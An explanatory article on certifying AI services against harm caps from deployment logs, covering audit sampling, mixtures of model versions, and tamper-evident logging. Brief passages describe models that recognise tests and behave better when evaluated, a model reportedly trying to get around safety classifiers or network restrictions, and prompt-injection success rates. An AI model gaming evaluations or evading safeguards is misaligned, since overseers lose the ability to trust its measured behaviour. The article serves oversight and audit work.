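# Certifying from deployment logs that an AI system stays within its harm limits

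## What an outside auditor is asked to certify from a log

To certify an AI system, an outside auditor reads its deployment log and judges whether the provider, the organisation that runs the system, kept to its declared harm cap. The auditor does not run the system and saw none of the exchanges. The harm cap is an upper limit on the harm the system will do, such as harmful replies to at most 0.5% of risky requests in a stated month. The deployment log is the provider's record of the system's exchanges with the public, and each entry holds a request, its reply and some accompanying data. A single product name may cover several model versions, with each request going to one of them at random, so the auditor also needs to know which version answered.

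*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of work verification, meaning the ability of developers or third parties to check claims about an AI system's development, behaviour, capabilities and safety. Some proposals are much broader, such as the one in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) for outsiders to assess the safety and security practices of whole companies. A harm cap is one number for one service over one period, so it should be easier to check.

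### What an entry holds

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, require only the type of operation and the provider's name on every call. They recommend also recording an identifier for the reply, the name of the model that produced it and counts of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). A separate field records the model the caller requested, since a different one may have answered. Logging the text of the prompt and reply is opt-in, with a warning that the text is likely to contain personal information. An auditor reading a log kept to the defaults can therefore learn that a named model returned 180 tokens, but not what those tokens were.

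*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a core record for each log entry. The record contains an event identifier, the time, the system and actor, the event type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a free field for details, and two hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. One hash covers the entry itself, and the other is copied from the previous entry. To protect privacy, the paper's software can store hashes of the request and reply instead of their text. The auditor can then confirm that a text disclosed later is the original, but cannot judge a reply from its hash.

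*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant log entries, nobody can decide from the log whether the system followed the rule, however many events the log holds. An auditor checking a harm cap needs the log to record at least the time, the request, the reply, the version of the system that answered and whatever marks the request as risky.

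### The certificate and its error probability

A certificate is the auditor's statement that the provider respected the cap over a named scope and period, with a stated probability of error. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) says such a statement must specify the exact configuration (model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits), the expected mix of situations, the failure threshold, the error level, how long the claim lasts, and what takes over when it lapses. He requires this detail because an obligation applies to a deployment rather than to the model that a benchmark score describes.

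The error probability is the chance that a system at or above its cap would get a certificate through a lucky draw of entries. Suppose the auditor picks entries at random from the risky requests and certifies only if none of the replies is harmful. A system exactly at the 0.5% cap yields a clean sample of *n* entries with probability 0.995ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 598. For a cap of 1%, the required sample is 299. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure for keeping false certification under five percent. deVadoss's exact rule also allows some harmful replies. After *k* harmful replies in *n* entries, the auditor certifies only if a system at the cap would produce *k* or fewer with probability at most 5%. One harmful reply raises the required sample at the 0.5% cap from 598 to 947.

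The 5% is the maximum chance that a provider over its cap gets a certificate, not the chance that a particular certificate is false. If every provider that applied were over its cap, at most about one in twenty would get a certificate, and all of those certificates would be false. The 5% also doesn't limit how often a good provider is turned away. A system with a true rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the cap, has only a 55% chance of a clean sample of 598, so an auditor who insists on the smallest sample will turn it away nearly half the time. A larger sample, with a few harmful replies permitted, makes such rejections less likely but requires more judging.

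### Testing, alarms and blocking

Most published safety evidence comes from tests before release. The arithmetic above applies to those tests too, but their inputs don't come from the deployment being certified. Kaur lists three conditions for carrying a test result over to deployment: enough trials, inputs that resemble real use, and robustness that extends beyond the test prompts. Random entries from a complete log meet the second condition for the period they cover, because they are real use. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) add that controlled tests miss the dynamics of real use, that the same input can produce different outputs, and that some models can detect an evaluation.

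A system that recognises when it is being tested can invalidate a certificate. deVadoss models a system that recognises a test item with probability *d* and, when it does, cuts its failure rate by a fraction *ε*, so that a true rate *p* appears as *p*(1 − *dε*). If the true rate is 1%, double the cap, and *d* and *ε* are both 0.9, the test shows a rate of 0.19%, and the chance of finding no failures in a sample of 598 rises from about 0.25% to 32%. He recommends sampling real traffic and keeping the selection secret until the system has replied.

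An alarm uses the same statistics as a certificate, but it starts from the presumption that the rate is acceptable, rather than that the provider has broken the cap, and it limits how often it goes off falsely. After 50 harmless replies, an alarm should stay silent, but an auditor should still refuse the certificate, because a system exactly at the cap would produce 50 harmless replies in a row 78% of the time. Alarms are useful for limiting damage. In an experiment in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), with 48 deployments of 24 tasks each, an alarm cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per deployment and revoked 45 of the 48 deployments.

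A filter inspects each reply or action and blocks those it judges harmful before they take effect. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds for checking an agent's actions this way and keeping a tamper-evident record. A filter lowers the harm rate, but its count of blocked replies can't be used to estimate that rate, because the harmful replies that reach users are the ones it let through.

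### The argument behind a certificate

The auditor's conclusion depends on six premises.

1. The cap is well defined: the declaration settles which requests count, what makes a reply harmful and when the period starts and ends. Otherwise two competent auditors can read one log and reach opposite conclusions.
2. The log is unaltered, a property called integrity. Without it, the provider can rewrite a harmful reply after learning that the auditor has picked it.
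3. The log is complete: every event in scope has an entry. If some do not, the auditor is measuring the harm rate among the exchanges that the provider kept.
4. The entries show what the system really served and which version produced it, which is the question of provenance. If they do not, the auditor may be judging replies that no user received, or crediting one version with another's behaviour.
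5. The judge, a person or a classifier, identifies harmful entries correctly. A judge who misses half of them turns a true rate of 0.8% into a measured 0.4%.
6. The statistical conclusion holds as the log grows, however often the auditor looks. An ordinary 5% test, repeated on a growing log for long enough, will sooner or later pass a system that sits exactly at its cap.

The error probability accounts only for chance in the sampling. The stated figure would still be 5% even if half the harmful entries were missing from the log.

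Election auditors have long separated checking a result against the record from checking the record itself. In a risk-limiting audit, officials inspect paper ballots, often a random sample, and if the reported result is wrong they correct it with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the risk limit. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) defines a correct result as the one a full hand count of the paper would give, and warns that such an audit in general cannot detect an unreliable paper trail. *RiLACS* (2021), which treats these audits as tests that continue ballot by ballot, also assumes a trustworthy paper record. Voters can check their own ballots before casting them, but users of an AI service normally never see the log entries the provider writes about them.

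### From a vague promise to an auditable claim

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call a claim auditable when it specifies four things before any verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the decision rule. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. They adapted this definition from accountants' conditions for accepting an assurance engagement. An auditor can tell without opening a log that "Our assistant rarely gives harmful answers" is not auditable, because it names no policy, period, records or decision rule.

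An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim. The claim is supported when the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each action conforms. It is contradicted when the records establish a violation. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. For example, suppose a firm promises that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version of this claim covers only emails with attachments that the firm's AI agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, under version 3 of a policy requiring prior approval of the recipient and the attachment. If the authorization server's log is complete, a single such email with no approval in that log contradicts the claim, even if there was a click in a chat window.

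Zhao and colleagues deal with claims about every action and leave sampling aside, so a harm cap still needs a decision rule for rates. Behera and Payal (2026) supply one in *Post-Audit Mirage*. Their monitor computes a range of plausible harm rates. It approves the system if the top of the range is at or below the threshold, holds it back if the bottom is above the threshold, and otherwise returns "cannot determine". They also show how forcing an answer leads to errors. They built 272 pairs of simulated deployments, each pairing a safe deployment with a harmful one that has an identical audit record. Any rule based only on those records treats both members of a pair alike, so a rule that abstains 20% of the time must be wrong at least 40% of the time on one of them. Undecided outcomes may be common in practice. With fresh harm data and a conservative bound, only four of the 18 settings they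 tried gave reliable answers within 20,000 attempted observations.

Here is the vague promise rewritten, with invented details.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as stated | "Our assistant rarely gives harmful answers." |
| Policy and version | Harm policy, version 4, which defines a risky request and a harmful reply. Harmful replies go to at most 0.5% of risky requests. |
| Scope and period | All risky requests to the public chat service, 1–31 October 2026, whichever of the two declared model versions answered |
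| Records and writers | Exchange log with full text and version (the provider); count and fingerprints of replies delivered (an independent network gateway); labels (judges whom the auditor appoints) |
| Decision rule | After the log closes, the auditor draws 2,000 risky entries at random. Supported: 0 to 4 harmful. Contradicted: 16 or more. Undecidable: 5 to 15, or any unexplained mismatch between log and gateway. |
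| Out of reach | What users did with the replies; behaviour in November |

A system exactly at the cap would average ten harmful replies in such a sample, with four or fewer about 3% of the time and sixteen or more about 5% of the time. The last row follows the worksheet that Zhao and colleagues use. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which builds on their result, also requires an explicit statement of what a record does not establish.

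One proven exception disproves a claim about every action, whatever else is missing from the log. A rate also depends on the number of harmless entries, so losing some of them can make a compliant provider appear to exceed its cap. If a log holds 100,000 risky requests with 600 harmful replies, the logged rate is 0.6%. If the provider had lost the records of another 25,000 harmless exchanges, the true rate would be 0.48%, which is under the cap. This is why the mismatch clause in the table blocks a contradiction as well as a certificate.

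### Honest, careless and adversarial providers

How much the auditor has to prove depends on whether the provider is honest. An honest provider records everything in scope accurately and hands it over. The auditor can then assume the log is complete and accurate, and concentrate on definitions, judging and sampling.

A careless provider can mislead an auditor without meaning to. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the software that runs AI agents and records what they do. One widely used program, SWE-agent, accepts a single tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, the program rejected the reply, requested a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs in one set of experiments. The records showed no sign of the gap, which the researchers found because they kept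 a separate log outside the program. Overall, 33 of the 365 unaltered records they compared were misleading. A harm rate calculated from incomplete records can still be accurate if the losses are unrelated to harm, but not if a bug drops, say, the long conversations in which most of the harm occurs.

An adversarial provider omits, invents or alters log entries to pass the audit. Omission takes by far the least work. Suppose the true record is 100,000 risky requests with 800 harmful replies, a rate of 0.8%. Deleting 400 harmful entries, 0.4% of the log, lowers the apparent rate to 0.40%. Inventing harmless exchanges to reach the same rate would take 100,000 forgeries. Sealing the log afterwards does not help if the provider falsifies it while writing it. Dai and colleagues made one program omit or fabricate material in 28 runs, and its chain of hashes passed verification every time. In all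 sixteen agent frameworks they examined, only the software under audit wrote the record.

Subtler methods include declaring an easier mix of requests than the provider really faces and influencing the judges. deVadoss proposes to deter the first with a penalty based on actual traffic, but his only answer to the second is to make the judges independent. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem" of preventing deception in safety evaluations, named after the carmaker whose engines ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test.

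The auditor cannot tell from the log alone which kind of provider wrote it, so the certificate has to name the kind it allows for. Ideally, the guarantee would hold even if the provider cheats. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) states such a guarantee for cryptographic checks of a model's accuracy: if the auditor accepts, the true error is, with high probability, no more than a small margin above the declared limit. Whether the auditor can certify the October claim depends on who controls the gateway. If the provider does, the auditor has only the provider's account of what the service sent, and if the provider is adversarial, a clean sample of any size leaves the claim undecidable.

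## Harm caps and randomly routed model versions

The October claim in the table above covers a chat service with two declared model versions. Providers often run two versions at once for a while, to compare them or to release a new one in stages. A provider may also mix versions permanently because neither is acceptable alone. For example, a chatbot that has learned to turn down dangerous requests will usually turn down some innocent ones too, and the people affected disagree about which error is worse. A deployed mixture is a randomly routed set of versions, and its routing weights are the declared probabilities of each version.

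In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) model the choice of mixture as one that any stakeholder can veto. A stakeholder, such as a safety team, a regulator or a customer, has a score for each version and accepts a mixture if the mixture's average score reaches the stakeholder's minimum. With three versions, the possible mixtures fill a triangle with one version at each corner. For each stakeholder, a straight line across the triangle separates the mixtures they accept from those they reject. In one of the paper's examples, each version alone fails at least one stakeholder's minimum, but all three stakeholders accept a mixture of 25%, 60% and 15%.

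### The strict version and the lenient version

Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, give an example with two versions of a chatbot.

| | Harmful replies to risky prompts | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Strict version | 0.2% | 12% |
| Lenient version | 1% | 2% |
| Two thirds strict, one third lenient | 0.47% | 8.7% |
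| Limit | 0.5% (safety team) | 9% (hospital) |

If a share *w* of conversations goes to the strict version, the harm rate is 0.2*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 − 0.8*w* percent, and the refusal rate is 12*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 10*w* percent. The safety team's limit requires *w* to be at least 62.5%, and the hospital's limit requires it to be at most 70%. A share of two thirds is within this range, so the mixture meets both limits although neither version does on its own.

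If a regulator caps harmful replies at 0.3%, at least 87.5% of conversations must go to the strict version, which would raise refusals to 10.75%. The hospital still allows at most 70% of conversations to go to that version, so no mixture meets all three limits. Choo and colleagues take such a result to mean that the provider needs better versions or extra safeguards.

The provider still has to deploy something in the meantime. Teh and Goldberg look for the mixture that the fewest stakeholders reject, which can be computed exactly in reasonable time for a handful of versions. Here, a mixture that is two thirds strict breaks only the regulator's limit and one that is 87.5% strict breaks only the hospital's, so counting rejections does not decide between them. A companion paper, Teh and Goldberg's *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), measures by how much a mixture breaks each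 limit. In a similar example there, a customer tolerates 10% refusals. Running the cautious version for all conversations or for 75% of them breaks only that customer's limit, but the first exceeds it by five percentage points and the second by two.

Both papers are about satisfying stakeholders, but a provider may consult only some of them. Teh and Goldberg prove that if a provider follows a fixed rule and consults only some stakeholders, all the others may reject the mixture it picks, even when another mixture would be acceptable to everyone. Consulting a random sample works much better. In simulations with 500 stakeholders, a mixture chosen using the answers of 120 randomly sampled stakeholders drew, on average, fewer than ten rejections beyond those drawn by the best possible mixture.

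A fixed mixture makes sense only when the provider has at least two aims. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) point out in *False Floors* that a mixture's harm rate is an average of the versions' rates, so it can never be lower than the safest version's rate. A provider that declares only a harm cap and still runs a mixture is therefore also pursuing something else, probably helpfulness or cost. Limiting harm is in tension with helpfulness. The least harmful of the 44 models they compared refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports on both harmful responses and refusals of harmless requests. For the later Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic accepted that its filters would block some benign uses in exchange for a wider safety margin against cyberattacks.

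### When the average is exact

For *m* versions with routing weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₘ and harm rates *r*₁, …, *r*ₘ, the rate of the mixture is

*r* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*r*ₘ.

Teh and Goldberg note that this is exact for average rates. It requires that the router ignore the content of requests, so that every version faces the same mix, and that each version's rate come from the mix of requests that the certificate covers. Each version's weight must also be its share of whatever the cap counts. In the example, the router assigns conversations, but the cap counts replies to risky prompts. If people talking to the lenient version send twice as many risky prompts per conversation, half of all risky prompts go to that version, and the harm rate is 0.6%, which is over the cap even though the router did exactly what the provider declared.

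The formula gives an expected rate, and the actual rate in a particular month will differ from it by chance. Over 100,000 risky requests, the mixture would produce 467 harmful replies on average, with about a 6% chance of producing more than the 500 that the cap allows. Over 10,000 requests, the chance of exceeding the cap is about 28%. A declaration should therefore specify whether the cap limits the underlying rate or the rate that actually occurred. An auditor who samples a closed log is estimating the rate that occurred. Teh and Goldberg's model excludes requirements on variance and on realised outcomes, unless these can be written as limits on an average.

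An auditor doesn't need the formula to certify a month that has ended, because a random sample from a complete log estimates the overall rate directly, however the router works. The formula is useful for predicting the rate from separate tests of each version and for calculating how the rate would change if the provider changed the weights. For either purpose, the auditor has to check that the router used the declared weights.

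### What a cap can count

A limit of "at most 0.5% harmful" can mean several things. The limits below are made-up examples for a service that receives 10 million requests a month, of which 100,000 are risky.

| Kind of cap | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Per request | Harmful replies to at most 0.005% of all requests | Harmless traffic dilutes the rate |
| Per risky request | At most 0.5% of risky requests | The rate depends on what counts as risky |
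| Per user | At most 1% of users receive a harmful reply in a month | The auditor must link entries to people |
| Per group | At most 0.5% for adults and for minors separately | Small groups supply few entries |
| Per time window | At most 0.5% on every single day | Chance alone breaks it often |
| Cumulative count | At most 500 harmful replies in a month | It tightens as the service grows |
| Severity-weighted | At most 500 points, with more points for worse replies | Somebody has to choose the points |

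The choice of denominator can change a rate severalfold. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, compared with 0.01% of messages. For emotional reliance on the chatbot, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These are rates of distress rather than harmful replies, but a larger denominator would shrink a harm cap in the same way. The 467 harmful replies in the example are 0.47% of risky requests and 0.0047% of all requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That figure doesn't show how often the model did so when it met such an obstacle.

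Counting only risky requests prevents this dilution, but then the definition of "risky" matters. OpenAI explains that its detection system must flag some safe conversations to catch a useful share of the rare unsafe ones. If half of the requests marked risky are harmless and get harmless replies, the measured harm rate is half the rate for truly risky requests. A provider could loosen its risk filter until the measured rate fell below the cap, without altering any log entries. It could also use its own accounts to send prompts that count as risky but are easy to answer safely. The declaration should fix the filter for the whole period and exclude the provider's own traffic.

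A low average rate of harm can hide a high rate in one group. Suppose minors send a tenth of the risky requests. If 3% of the replies to those requests are harmful, compared with 0.18% for adults, the overall rate is 0.46%. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) acknowledges that its method keeps the average rate of violations below a target but can let some subgroups exceed it.

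Averaging over time can also hide a bad day. Twenty-nine days at 0.4% and one day at 3% average out to 0.49%. A daily cap would catch the bad day, but the service has only about 3,300 risky requests a day, so at a steady true rate of 0.47% it would exceed 0.5% on roughly two days in five by chance. A daily cap therefore has to be looser than a monthly one. A rate cap also doesn't limit total harm, because a service that grows tenfold at a constant rate will produce ten times as many harmful replies without breaking the cap. A cap on the cumulative count does limit total harm, but it ignores how many people were served well.

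### Retries and long conversations

Suppose a user sends the same risky prompt 100 times, and each try has an independent 0.47% chance of a harmful reply. The chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − (1 − 0.0047)¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, even though the system stays within its average-rate cap throughout.

The 37% chance assumes that the router picks a version afresh for every try. If it keeps each user on one version instead, the chance is 18% for users of the strict version and 63% for users of the lenient one. With two thirds of users on the strict version, the average is 33%. The average harm rate is 0.47% under both arrangements, so a per-user cap can distinguish between them while a per-request cap can't.

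Repeated attempts on a real system are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of an older Anthropic model against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would have given about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

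One likely reason is that some attacks work much better than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, and find that the risk is often concentrated in the few queries with the highest probabilities. For queries with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one harmful output is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). If one risky prompt in a hundred works 47% of the time and the rest never work, the average is still 0.47%, but 100 retries of a randomly chosen prompt succeed only about 1% of the time, and anyone who knows a working prompt needs about two tries. So 37% is an upper limit for someone who resends a random prompt, but not for someone who rewords it or copies what worked for others.

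A provider could cap the risk of the worst query instead of the average risk, but the worst-query risk is hard to measure. Jones and colleagues forecast it by fitting a curve to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test and extending the curve. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer but not to certify a system.

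OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. In May 2026 it wrote that some risks become clear only over time, from signals spread across many messages. A judge who sees one reply at a time could mark every reply in such a conversation harmless. For this kind of harm, the cap should count conversations or users, even though the auditor would then have fewer units to sample and more to read in each.

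### Routers that read the request

Many services don't route requests at random. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) describes a router that chooses between faster chat models and slower reasoning models based on the conversation's context, and a plan to send conversations that show signs of acute distress to a reasoning model. The routing weights then differ from request to request, so each model's overall share of traffic no longer determines the harm rate.

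Suppose one risky request in ten is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. The strict version gives harmful replies to 0.1% of ordinary risky requests and 1.1% of jailbreaks, and the lenient version to 0.5% and 5.5%. These figures are invented, but they average to Teh and Goldberg's 0.2% for the strict version and 1% for the lenient one. If the router sends two thirds of risky requests to the strict version at random, the rate of harmful replies is 0.47%. With the same shares, the rate falls to 0.33% if every jailbreak goes to the strict version and rises to 0.73% if every jailbreak goes to the lenient one. A provider could declare the same weights in all three cases.

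Routing by content can therefore beat any fixed mixture in principle. Bhatti and Vaddina found that it gained little in practice when the test requests came from categories the router had not been trained on. Their router lowered the harm rate by an average of 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points compared with the best single model chosen in advance. In most of the groups of models they tried, it sent every new request to that model.

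Routing also makes refusals harder to count. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes flagged requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, one testing firm included the replacement answers in its scores, while another published two sets of scores, one with those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. A hospital with a 9% limit on refusals would have to decide whether a request answered by the replacement model counts as a refusal before anyone could check the limit.

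A change in who is asking can break a cap even if the router and the versions stay the same. In the example with jailbreaks, raising their share of requests from 10% to 12% lifts the harm rate under random routing to 0.51%, and raising it to 20% lifts the rate to 0.70%. Bhatti and Vaddina show how poorly safety on familiar requests can predict safety on new ones. They picked the least harmful of their 44 models on some categories of request and then tested it on others, where its harm rate averaged 11.3%. On each of those other sets, at least one of the 44 models gave no harmful replies.

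A cap that is supposed to protect the public should apply to the rate at which users actually received harmful replies, even though a provider could then fail because more attackers turned up. The provider can also publish an adjusted rate, which is a fairer measure of its conduct. This rate is calculated for a fixed reference mix of requests, much as statisticians adjust death rates for age.

### One catastrophic reply among many trivial ones

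A month with 467 mildly insulting replies can have the same harm rate, 0.47%, as a month with 466 of them and one working recipe for a nerve agent. A severity-weighted cap can distinguish the two. If an insult scores one point and the recipe 1,000, the first month scores 467 and the second 1,466, so only the second exceeds a limit of 500. But if the recipe scores only ten points, the second month scores 476 and passes. *RADE* (2026), a framework for routing requests between models, recommends routing partly on how severe a failure would be, so the provider must at least choose some weights before anything goes wrong.

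Average severity is still linear in the routing weights, so weighting replies by severity doesn't complicate the arithmetic of mixtures. But one reply can dominate the total, and a random sample will probably miss it. A separate limit for catastrophic replies is clearer but very hard to certify by sampling. To certify a rate below one in a million at the 5% error level, an auditor would need about three million entries with no catastrophic replies. Assurance against such harms therefore has to come mostly from safeguards that block these replies and from investigating every incident, rather than from a certificate based on a sampled log.

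### Should a cap limit an average at all?

Capping average harm is practical because an auditor can estimate the average from a random sample without knowing who the users are, and a provider can calculate in advance how changing the weights will affect it. Such a cap also allows occasional failures. A large service would break a cap of zero harmful replies almost immediately unless it refused nearly everything, and the hospital in the example already objects to a 12% refusal rate. When harms are similar and mostly minor, multiplying the average by the traffic gives a fair measure of the total damage.

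The strongest argument against averages is that the provider in the mixture example knowingly sends a third of conversations to a version with twice the permitted harm rate, and the service complies only because the other two thirds go to a safer version. Everyone faces the same risk until the router chooses a version, but then those sent to the worse one face more. A regulator could reasonably accept this for rude replies and reject it for advice to suicidal users. Averages also let the provider offset a serious failure in one place with good results elsewhere, as the examples of minors and the single bad day show.

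Adding limits is a better response to these objections than abandoning the average. A sensible declaration would cap the average rate per risky request, set a higher ceiling that no single version may exceed, and add separate caps for vulnerable groups and for users who retry. Each extra limit needs its own labelled entries and its own share of the error probability, so the provider and the auditor should add only those that address a harm they expect.

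### Other ways to combine a helpful and a cautious model

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) replaces the random choice with a rule based on confidence. A helpful or cheap model, the Primary, scores the possible answers. If the top score exceeds all the others by more than a threshold, the system uses that answer. Otherwise a more cautious model or a person, the Guardian, chooses among the answers that scored close to the top. A few hundred past examples are enough to set the threshold so that the expected loss on a new request stays within a chosen limit.

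On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, the method with a budget of 10% sent 62% of questions to the Guardian and reached 76.6% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for the Guardian alone. This was 3.1 percentage points higher than random routing achieved with the same use of the Guardian. The method beat random routing at four of the five budgets tested, and also in a test on pairs of replies in which the more helpful reply was less safe.

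The guarantee differs from a harm cap because it limits loss relative to the Guardian. If every available answer is harmful, choosing the least harmful one counts as no loss. To get an absolute limit, the provider would have to add the Guardian's own harm rate. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration examples, and it assumes that new requests resemble the old ones. It doesn't give an auditor a stated chance of error for a particular month. Overman and Bayati tested only multiple-choice tasks, and they note that free text would need specially designed measures of loss.

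*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) addresses the case where a model may be malicious. In a plain mixture, users receive such a model's harmful outputs whenever the router picks it. The paper's algorithm instead draws a candidate reply from a randomly chosen model and computes each model's probability of producing that reply. It accepts the reply with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest of these values divided by the average of all of them, and it returns no answer if it rejects *R* candidates. For every prompt, the chance of an unsafe reply is at most *R* times the average chance for the *s* safest models. With the strict and lenient versions, *s* = 1 and *R* = 2, the harm rate would be at most 0.4%, which meets the safety team's limit however often the lenient version produces harmful replies.

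Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little in the replies they are likely to give, in which case the system will often give no answer. With *s* = 1, a malicious model can also prevent the system from answering. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), tries to improve safety by identifying models that are unsafe on a particular task and excluding them from the decision. With either method, the hospital would presumably count a missing answer as a refusal, so the provider could use the method only if refusals stayed within the hospital's 9% limit.

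## Showing that the log has not been altered

The auditor needs to know that nobody has changed the log since the provider wrote it. At a true harm rate of 0.8%, the October sample of 2,000 entries will contain about 16 harmful replies, and a certificate allows at most four. A provider that can still edit the log after the draw needs to rewrite only about 12 of them to pass. Cryptographic methods that make such edits detectable are decades old and take little compute.

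### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, 32 bytes in the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different hash. Collisions, which are pairs of different inputs with the same hash, must exist because there are more possible inputs than 32-byte values, but nobody knows how to find one for SHA-256. Anyone who has the hash of a text can therefore recognise an altered copy.

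A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one key private and publishes the other. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. A provider that signs a hash can't plausibly deny having signed it later. The auditor has to obtain the public key separately from the log, since a forger could supply a false log along with a matching false key.

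A commitment is a short published value that fixes data without revealing it. A plain hash fixes the data but may not hide it, because an outsider can hash guesses until one matches, as Valsorda points out about email addresses in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*. The provider therefore hashes each text together with a long random number and keeps both secret. To open the commitment, it gives the auditor the text and the number, and the auditor recomputes the hash. The same method works for any data, including a model's weights.

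### The hash chain

In a hash chain, each step hashes the previous result together with the next entry. If *e*ⱼ is entry *j*, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, then

*c*ⱼ = H(*c*ⱼ₋₁ ‖ *e*ⱼ), starting from a fixed value *c*₀.

Changing the third entry changes *c*₃ and every value after it. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves that the last value fixes the whole log. Suppose two different logs of the same length end in the same value. If the inputs to the last step differ, they are a collision. If the inputs are identical, the last entries match and so do the previous chain values, so the same argument applies one step earlier. Because the logs differ somewhere, working backwards must reach a collision.

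A hash chain can reveal changes to the log only if someone other than the provider holds the last value. Otherwise, the provider can rewrite an entry and recompute all the later values in moments, producing a chain that is still consistent.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, address a related problem, in which an intruder takes over the machine that keeps the log. The machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted computer. It uses the key to compute a check value for each entry, then replaces the key with a hash of itself and erases the old one. An intruder finds only the current key and, because the hash can't be reversed, can't forge check values for earlier entries. In an earlier version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, they warn that no security measure can protect entries written after the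 intruder has gained control. Their method protects an honest AI provider against hackers and rogue employees. It doesn't protect an auditor against the provider, which controls the machine from the start and can keep a copy of the first key.

### The tree and its two proofs

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assumed that the party keeping the log is untrusted and that auditors keep it honest by demanding proofs. In a hash chain, these proofs are long because the auditor needs every step between the entry and the last value. For a random entry in a log of 80 million, the proof could take 800 megabytes. Their version of a Merkle tree, a structure that hashes entries in pairs and then hashes the results in pairs, reduced that proof to about 3 kilobytes.

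Here is such a tree for eight entries. Each name shows which entries the hash covers.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | root = H(abcd, efgh) |
| Groups of four | abcd = H(ab, cd); efgh = H(ef, gh) |
| Pairs | ab = H(a, b); cd = H(c, d); ef = H(e, f); gh = H(g, h) |
| Entries | a to h, the hashes of entries 1 to 8 |

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For entry 3, the provider sends the entry and three hashes: d, ab and efgh. The auditor hashes the entry to get c, combines c with d to get cd, combines ab with cd to get abcd, and combines abcd with efgh. If the result equals the published root, entry 3 is in the log at that position. Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Thirty doublings give just over a billion entries, so a proof for a log of that size needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

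A consistency proof shows that entries have only been added to the end of a log. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had six entries, which was H(abcd, ef). The log now has eight, and the provider sends abcd, ef and gh. The auditor checks that H(abcd, ef) equals the saved root and that H(abcd, H(ef, gh)) equals the new one. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged, because the same abcd and ef produce both roots. For a log of a billion entries, the proof needs at most 31 hashes.

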